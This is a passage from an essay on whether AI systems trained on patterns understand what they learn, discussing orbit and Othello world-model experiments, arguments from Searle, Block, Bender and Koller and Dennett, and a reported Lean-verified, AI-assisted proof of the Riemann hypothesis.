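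*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines a similar gap for stories about people:

gap = accuracy in identifying what a person thinks or feels − accuracy in using this to predict or judge behaviour

The paper notes that a gap near zero can mean a model is good at both or bad at both. A positive gap is also ambiguous, because predicting what someone will do takes common sense and knowledge of the situation as well as knowledge of what they think.

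### Do people show the same gap?

Mancoridis and colleagues believe that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is, and that the models they tested made mistakes such a person would not make. They give examples but did not test any people on the tasks. The blogger who criticised the paper objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, but still doubts that people would do as badly as the models. That is a guess, though probably a good one for haikus.

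Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, found that his students could recite Newton's third law, which says that the forces two objects exert on each other are equal and opposite, and that most could use it in numerical problems. But when he asked about a heavy truck hitting a light car, many said that the truck exerts the larger force. These students could state the law without understanding it, so by Mancoridis and colleagues' definition, stating it correctly isn't a keystone even for people.

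The students' mistakes do support the other half of the theory, that human misunderstandings follow a pattern. Someone who thinks the heavier object always pushes harder will give the same wrong answer about a truck and a car as about an adult and a child on skates. A teacher who knows about this belief can predict the next mistake, just as one could predict which blocks Karmiloff-Smith's six-year-olds would fail to balance. GPT-4o's contradictions about its own examples look much less orderly. When any system gets things wrong, it is therefore worth asking whether its errors follow from a mistaken rule, and if so, which one, as well as how often they occur.

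## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

To say which rule a system's errors follow, researchers need a subject where they know both the pattern and its explanation. Planetary motion is one. In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, a flattened circle, with the sun at one of two special points inside it. He also worked out how a planet's speed changes along the way, so he could predict where it would be on a given date. But he couldn't explain why planets move like this. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of force:

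F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits alone, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. The transformer, which had 109 million weights, learned to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

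That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets don't move far between observations. Guessing that a planet stays where it is would score about 0.998, measured against a baseline of guessing the middle of its orbit. But the network's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays still, so the network had learned how planets move.

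The network could have predicted the orbits without the law of gravity. Because planets pull on each other only weakly, Vafa and colleagues left those forces out, and every simulated planet followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's laws were enough to predict every orbit in the training data.

### The inductive bias test

Accurate predictions couldn't show whether the network was predicting orbits as Kepler did or as Newton did, so Vafa and colleagues used a four-step test of how it learned new tasks. A few examples always fit many different rules, as in the plus and quus puzzle, so how a learner extends them reveals which rules it favours. This preference is called its inductive bias.

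1. Choose a task whose answers depend only on the quantities in the theory. For Newton these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state of the system.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few examples of the task.
3. Record its answers for new cases.
4. Repeat this with many tasks, and compare the answers with those of an "oracle", a simple program that receives the state directly.

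The orbit test had 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The right answer was a weighted sum of six numbers describing the state, with different random weights for each task. A learner that could already extract the six numbers would only have to find the six weights. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### Five formulas for gravity

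Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the answers:

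| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. If *m*₁ is the planet's mass as a fraction of the sun's, which is at most a thousandth in these simulations, the second formula is practically constant at 0.54. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers all five times, so the procedure can find the law when the answers follow it.

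Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The researchers drew the samples at random from the answers of a single fine-tuned network, which can't have switched laws depending on which answers they drew. More probably, the answers followed no short formula, and the program fitted a different chance pattern in each sample.

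Even someone who knew the law of gravity would have had trouble with part of the task. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but nobody can work out the mass from the planet's positions, because heavy and light planets accelerate alike and so follow almost the same orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements should reveal both masses. The formula this time was *m*₁/e^*r*, which correctly gets weaker with distance but is still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces within each orbit so that the masses didn't matter. The network therefore did fail, even if the five formulas make the failure look worse than it was.

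### Language models that have read Newton

The orbit network was not trained on physics books. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three language models whose training data surely included many: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas that fitted them were simpler than the orbit network's, but they were also evidence that the models weren't applying the law of gravity.

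The task was solvable. In the example prompt, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 units from the sun, so under an inverse-square law the force rises by about 11 per cent. A model that multiplied each known force value by the squared distance would have got nearly the same result every time.

These models could recite the law of gravity but didn't apply it, like Ryle's chess player with his maxims. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and failing to guess this is different from failing to understand what forces do. Repeating the experiment with the numbers labelled would be more informative. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and current ones are much better at mathematics.

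### Legal moves and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello. Two earlier papers had shown that editing Othello-GPT's internal record of the board changes its moves: *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

The five types of network that Vafa and colleagues trained were also good at the game's rules. Their top choice was a legal move at least 99.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples, and checked two things. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, and different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer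 scored as follows:

| | Same board, same label | Different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning the game had not made the transformer any more likely to base its predictions on the board. It was especially likely to confuse two boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

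This test is harsher than it sounds because the labels are random. A good player might reasonably guess that two boards differing by a single disc have the same label, and she would lose points in the second column for it. Vafa and colleagues also report a result in the networks' favour. When fine-tuned to identify which colour has more discs, the transformer that had learned the game was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and one with no earlier training was right 75.4 per cent of the time. Learning the game would probably not have helped this much unless the transformer had picked up a lot about the board.

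So the two lines of research are compatible. The editing experiments indicate that a network uses its record of the board to choose moves, and the fine-tuning experiments indicate that it doesn't readily use that record for new tasks. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described small networks in much the same way in 1993, as containing knowledge that wasn't available to the networks themselves.

What the network learns also depends on the games it is trained on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the original network, which learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The probability it gives to illegal moves stays low, reaching 7.1 per cent near the end of a game. The researchers can use probes to identify which rule an illegal move breaks, but they haven't tested whether the network uses this information. They contrast it with a network that Vafa and others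 studied in 2024, which was trained on championship games. That network would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

### Did retraining erase the physics?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can destroy what a researcher wants to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged and fits a weighted sum of its internal activity to the force. In unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. After full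 fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05 with the true forces.

The model's internal record of speed and distance had weakened, but its record of mass had not. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. But Vafa and colleagues describe a larger force experiment with stars of varied mass that also failed, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation.

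Vafa and colleagues could also reply that the erasure supports them. A physicist who learns a new task about force will use what she knows about distance, while this network discarded its information about distance. That seems right about how the network learns, but the information could still have been there beforehand, and the probe is good evidence that it was. The probe's predictions were off by about a quarter on average, though, so it found a rough guide to the force rather than an exact law.

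### Seven thousand bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. Each bin gets its own vector, initially random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 12.

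It learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's vectors, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance. In a simpler experiment with points on a wave, they measured how the error in the map depends on the number of bins *V* and the amount of training data *D*:

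1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

The bins probably made the law harder to learn, but Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they call a poor map a deal breaker. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions very accurately despite the bins, so its later layers must have made up for much of what the first layer lacked. Internò and colleagues also found their rough record of the force in the later layers of a network of the same size.

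Liu and colleagues next gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks more robust, and they then predicted better than the best networks with bins.

They still didn't arrive at Newton. A network that could look back over 100 positions had encoded the ellipse, including the lengths of its two axes and the direction in which it points. When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, it encoded the force instead:

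| | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Long-range predictions | better | worse |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better because it is less sensitive to noise. Fitting an ellipse to 100 slightly wrong positions averages out their errors, while errors in just two positions carry over into the step calculated from them.

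### What the two-position task requires

Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, which is how quickly its velocity changes. Over a short time step, this gives a simple recipe for predicting its next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2 and units in which the acceleration is 1 at a distance of 1. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0) has moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, so the recipe gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

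A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate this pull, or something equivalent, to predict well. It was not given the rule that the pull weakens with the square of the distance, so it did learn something substantial from the data, although the task largely determined what it had to learn.

The same recipe makes the R² of 0.999 less surprising. Solving it for the acceleration gives

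acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

The horizontal and vertical parts of the force are thus close to weighted sums of three positions, and a linear probe can find any weighted sum. The probe could find them in a network that only held its two inputs and its prediction, even if the network never used the force in its calculation. The strength of the force isn't a weighted sum of positions, so the high score for strength is better evidence that the network calculates something like Newton's law.

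### Present or used

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and see whether its predictions change. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, did this with energy, which stays constant as a pendulum swings or a planet orbits. In a network that predicted a pendulum's motion, a probe could read the energy perfectly. Liao and Cao replaced the energy that the probe read with the energy from a different state of the pendulum, and the predicted next state hardly changed. They got the same result for a planet under an inverse-square force, though the probe read the energy less accurately there (R² = 0.80).

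The network may have held other copies of the energy that Liao and Cao didn't alter, and they accept that their method therefore underestimates how much the network uses the energy. Their result is still a reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that the network uses what the probe finds. But it doesn't carry over directly to force. To predict the next position from the current position and velocity, a network needs something that functions as the force, whereas it doesn't need to work out the energy.

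Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian network uses the force it encodes. The natural test is to increase the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends more sharply. Similar experiments have worked in larger models of physical systems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes research in which adding the internal pattern for a feature such as swirling motion made that feature appear in the predictions, and removing the pattern made it disappear.

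### Who supplied the theory?

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics, in which the current position and velocity determine what happens next. The plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes their method as giving the system "a few simple assumptions that match the structure of the physical world". Someone has to know or guess that structure before choosing the assumptions.

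Admittedly, "look only at the recent past" is a very general assumption that isn't specific to gravity. A researcher who had never heard of Newton might try it along with many others. But if she then chose the network that predicted best, she would choose the one with the long history and end up with a Keplerian model. She would need another reason to prefer the two-position network, such as wanting a law that also covers comets passing close to Jupiter, but the training data contained only single planets on perfect ellipses.

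The choice of two positions also depended on every star in Liu and colleagues' data having the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied, and a planet seen at the same two positions would curve more sharply around a heavier star. A network would therefore need at least three positions to estimate the strength of the star's pull and predict the next position. The Newtonian network learned how the force changes with distance around stars of one mass, but not how it depends on mass.

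Liu and colleagues say that their network has only implicit knowledge of force and doesn't output Newton's equations. They add that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Without Newton's law to guide the search, researchers would have seen only that the two-position network predicted orbits worse than the other network.

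## Arguments that learned patterns can never amount to understanding

A network that fails to find Newton's law in one experiment might find it in the next, so the orbit experiments can't show that learning from data never produces understanding. Some philosophers and linguists have argued for that conclusion on principle.

Descartes thought that a machine might produce particular words in response to particular stimuli, but that only reason could explain how people find suitable words in endlessly varied situations (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Language models can now find suitable words in most situations, so his argument no longer works against them. Later critics have mostly granted that a machine might talk as well as a person, but argued that it still wouldn't understand.

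### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He compares the shapes of the characters with those in the rulebook, copies out the reply it prescribes and pushes it back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. But Searle still doesn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

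He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs work on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, so a thought can be about lunch or the weather.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But if somebody asked him in Chinese what he likes to eat, he might write the Chinese word for "noodles" without knowing that the question was about food, and say "steak" when asked in English. His head would then contain two sets of states that hardly affect each other, and his sincere denial in English that he understands Chinese would be poor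 evidence about the set that produces the Chinese answers.

The "robot reply" is to connect the computer to a camera and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle says the camera would only send him more symbols. He adds that the reply concedes his point, because it admits that form is not enough for understanding. The reply does admit this, but people who think trained systems could understand don't have to claim that form is enough. They can say that a program understands only when it has the right connections to the world.

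Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, attack premise 3, that form doesn't suffice for content. They describe a man who wants to refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and declares the theory false. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Searle replies that physics explains how such waves produce light, whereas form has no causal powers at all. But a running program does have causal powers, because it is a physical process. The Churchlands show that premise 3 needs more support than a man's failure to notice any understanding in the Chinese room, though they don't show that the premise is false.

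According to Searle's argument, if the symbols mean nothing to the system, it neither knows nor is aware of the facts they state, and it doesn't understand why those facts hold. But the argument doesn't depend on learning. The rulebook could contain billions of weights from a training run or a linguist's perfect theory of Chinese, and Searle would not understand Chinese in either case. His argument therefore applies equally to a program that derives orbits from Newton's law, so it can't show that systems that learn patterns lack something that programs built on a theory have.

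### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's lookup-table machine supports a narrower conclusion. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he supposes that programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. To reply, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line.

1. The machine could converse for an hour as sensibly as a person.
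2. It has no intelligence of its own, because all the thinking was the programmers'.
3. So sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence.

Block argues that there is more to intelligence than giving good answers, and the same reasoning applies to understanding. He doesn't say that systems that learn from data lack intelligence or understanding. His argument also leaves open whether a system knows the facts it states, unless knowledge requires intelligence.

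Real programs have generated text from tables. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2025) gives an example from a collection of a million Spanish words, in which the phrase "unidos de" comes before "Norteamérica" seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" once. A program that has just written "unidos de" therefore picks "Norteamérica" with a probability of 7/13, or 0.54. It then looks up the latest two words and picks again.

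Such a program soon becomes incoherent because it looks back only two words. Giving it a longer memory makes the table impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million two-word sequences but 10⁸⁰ twenty-word sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost none of these have ever occurred in any text, so the table would have no counts for them. A language model that responds sensibly to long, unfamiliar passages can't be relying on such a table. It has to use the same weights for many different inputs.

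Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but his conclusion requires only that it be conceivable. The table's size does matter when we judge a real system, because a long and varied test rules out a table of conversations that would be too large to build. Such a test doesn't rule out a large collection of narrow rules like those some language models use for addition.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

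Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, focus on systems that learn from text. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

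The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, as B would have. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

1. To understand an expression is to connect it with something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
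2. A system trained only on form observes nothing outside language.
3. Form alone does not reveal what it is connected with.
4. So a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

GPT-2, an early language model, did give Bender and Koller useless advice about the bear. Later models give sensible advice, partly because their training text contains so much about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can still defend their argument by saying that the advice means something only to A.

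Premise 3 is more doubtful. The islanders mention umbrellas after mentioning rain because people use umbrellas when it rains, so patterns in their messages reflect patterns in the world. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, but it developed an internal record of the board and used it to choose moves. Bender and Koller could answer that nothing makes this a record of *discs*. A panel of 64 lamps that switched by the same rules would produce the same lists, so nothing in the network's training data distinguishes discs from lamps.

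That is correct, and it limits what anything can learn from form alone, but it matters less for understanding why something is so. A player can understand why a corner square is valuable in Othello equally well whether the game uses discs or lamps, because the explanation depends only on how the pieces affect each other.

The octopus also knows a lot about which messages follow which. But it lacks knowledge and awareness of the facts the messages are about, so it can't understand why those facts hold. Premise 2 doesn't apply to the many current models that also learn from images or from the results of running code. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to form and allowed that other kinds of data might help.

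### Knowledge for a task

In *From Task Structures to World Models*, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024) credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", a limited kind of knowledge that a model gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument for carrying out tasks. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people have, which involves structured models of how things work. A language model might acquire some worldly knowledge too, but they expect it to do so only to the extent that the benefit to its tasks justifies the effort.

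This fits the experiments well. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, when shortcuts are good enough. Liu and colleagues' orbit network encoded the force of gravity best when they gave it only two positions. Yildirim and Paul's "instrumental knowledge" is close to knowing how, and they don't establish that a model also knows the facts it uses.

Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson (2024) reply in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* that even this is too generous. A map doesn't know the way home, they say, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People make and use such tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people. The argument is roughly this:

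1. Only something with purposes of its own can know anything.
2. A language model has no purposes of its own, because it is a tool that people use for theirs.
3. So it knows nothing.

On this argument, a model cannot know any facts, however well it reasons. It also cannot be aware of them if Littlejohn is right that being aware of a fact is the same as knowing it. On Silva's definition, a model could still be aware of facts, since awareness requires only that it represent them truly through a reliable ability.

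The comparison with maps is limited, because a model can often work out an answer that nobody put into it, whereas a map gives no information about a road it doesn't show. Premise 1 also needs a defence, since a man who has lost all interest in life still knows his own address. Goddu and colleagues could say that he learned it when he still had purposes, but then they need to explain why his past purposes matter to what he knows now.

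Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, meaning competence at tasks, from human-like understanding. He recommends describing models in functional terms, to avoid having to choose between calling them minds and calling them parrots. One of his examples is a publisher's description of AI, in a policy, as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He would ask instead which tasks the publisher has in mind and how reliably a particular system performs them.

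That is good advice for publishers, but functional understanding is too broad a category to settle much here. It covers a model that answers from a bag of narrow rules, a model that uses one general procedure, and a model that can explain its answer and apply the explanation to new cases. These models differ in the ways that philosophers of understanding care about, and none needs a human-like body or feelings. Freire and colleagues similarly want to decide separately for each capacity whether an "as-if" description of a system justifies a stronger claim.

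### Competence before comprehension

Daniel Dennett denied that there must be a sharp line between systems that understand and systems that don't. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) argues that evolution produced competence before comprehension. People usually assume, mistakenly, that comprehension comes first and makes competence possible, as when an architect understands a design before anyone builds it. Termites build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of one. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do the calculations once done by people employed as "computers" without knowing what arithmetic is.

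Dennett thinks comprehension is made of competences and comes in degrees. Searle finds no understanding in a man copying shapes and concludes that understanding must be something more than competence. Dennett would reply that a single brain cell shows no understanding either.

Critics object that Dennett never says at what point competence turns into comprehension. He can answer that there doesn't have to be such a point. Biologists accept that mammals evolved gradually, without concluding that some reptile gave birth to the first one. The comparison is a good answer to the demand for an exact point, but biologists can also say what changed along the way, such as the jaw bones and the milk glands. Dennett needs to provide a similar list for comprehension.

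He does offer part of one. Words let people represent reasons, ask each other for them and examine their own, whereas a termite's behaviour has reasons that no termite represents. Karmiloff-Smith adds some detail with her account of children who first learn to do something and later break the procedure into its parts. But other steps remain unexplained, and adding more competences need not produce comprehension. For example, the network that adds on a circle could also learn to multiply and divide without becoming any better able to explain a sum.

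### A proof that nobody had understood

A more specific claim is that pattern learners can find regularities, as Kepler did, but can't produce a theory that explains them. The Riemann hypothesis is a good test case, because mathematicians knew the pattern very well and had been looking for an explanation since 1859.

The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that Bernhard Riemann used to study prime numbers. He proposed that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If so, primes are spread as evenly as they could be. A number near *t* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *t*, and adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657

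error of the estimate < √*x* × ln *x* / 8π

At a million, this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 130. Computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros and found every one on the line, but the checks didn't explain why the zeros were there or show that the next one would be.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked.

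### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting.

Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind there can be. Suppose there are *N* of them. Build a polynomial that is zero at each of these points *M* times over, while keeping its degree *D* low. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repetitions, so

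*N* × *M* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*M*

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros are each repeated 10 times can be zero at no more than 100 points. Differentiating the polynomial confirms that the zeros repeat, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge looked for a substitute and settled on a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied much of the technical argument. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his own summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. In the newspaper report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (2026), Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

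The proof contains an idea that people can follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes it as constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple example, a whole number divisible by both 2¹⁰ and 3¹⁰ must be either zero or at least 60,466,176 in size, so showing that it is smaller than that proves it is zero. The proof is also more than a record of regularities, because its method carries over to other cases. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math extended the method to further families of zeta functions, assuming three additional statements.

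### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The two communities confirmed four things:

1. The library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
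3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude didn't add an extra assumption.

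Lean checks that a proof's conclusion follows, but not how much anyone can learn from the proof. For example, one proof that every multiple of 4 from 4 to 400 is even goes through the hundred numbers and divides each by 2. Another uses the fact that 4*k* = 2 × 2*k*. Lean would accept both, even with a million irrelevant lines added, but only the second explains why the numbers are even.

Lean therefore can't show whether Claude grasped why the hypothesis is true. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves. But Claude couldn't have just guessed until Lean accepted the result. Lean can reject bad steps but doesn't suggest good ones, and there are too many possible arguments for blind guessing to have reached a proof this long. Claude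 must have had some way of telling promising steps from unpromising ones. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on whether Claude could also explain the steps and say what would change in a different case.

### What mathematicians said about it

Before proof assistants such as Lean, a mathematician who proved something had normally understood it, because people could check a proof only by following its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that convincing people and explaining the result used to be the same act, and that Lean separates them.

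*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that at the minute "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aristotle distinguished knowing that a thing is so from knowing why, and for a short time every mathematician alive had only the first kind of knowledge of this theorem. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all.

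Brian Conrad thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. One reader of the post added that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though no single person understands its whole proof. The comparison is only partly fair, because specialists understood each part of that proof when they wrote it.

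The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede propose in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that nothing counts as a proof unless people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. Oddly, this means that if mathematicians come to understand Alpöge's argument next year, it will become a proof without a line of it changing. It seems simpler to say that it has been a proof all along and that people will have come to understand it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, makes the underlying worry clearer by calling proofs a proxy for the real goal, which is human understanding. Proofs lose their value as a proxy once people can get them without that understanding.

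Experts may come to understand a model's proof fairly quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. OpenAI's paper ran to 49 pages, but Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks Radziwiłł had condensed the argument to half a page. Jonathan Keating, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that the proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with. So a model can produce an argument that explains something to experts, whether or not the model understood it.

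The Riemann proof is harder to understand. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it by 99.6 per cent, to 76,000 lines. Superinteressante argues that shortening a proof requires understanding it. That was surely true of Radziwiłł's half page. But Alpöge admitted that his code was full of garbage, and a program can delete unused lines without understanding the rest, so the shorter version is only weak evidence that Claude understood the proof.

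Explanations in ordinary mathematical language would be better evidence. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. The version of 22 November reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Lean had certified the complete argument the day before, so at that stage the systems had done much better at proving the theorem than at explaining it. Mancoridis and colleagues found the opposite gap in older models, which could explain concepts they failed to apply.

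The proof shows that systems trained on patterns can help to produce theory. It doesn't refute Searle, who would say that Claude handled 17 million lines of symbols without understanding any of them. But he would have to say the same even if Claude explained the proof perfectly.

The proof is only weak evidence that Claude can judge which ideas are worth trying, because Alpöge supplied some of that judgment by choosing to start from Stepanov's proof. A model working alone on a theorem could also make up for poor judgment by trying many directions, since Lean would reject invalid arguments.
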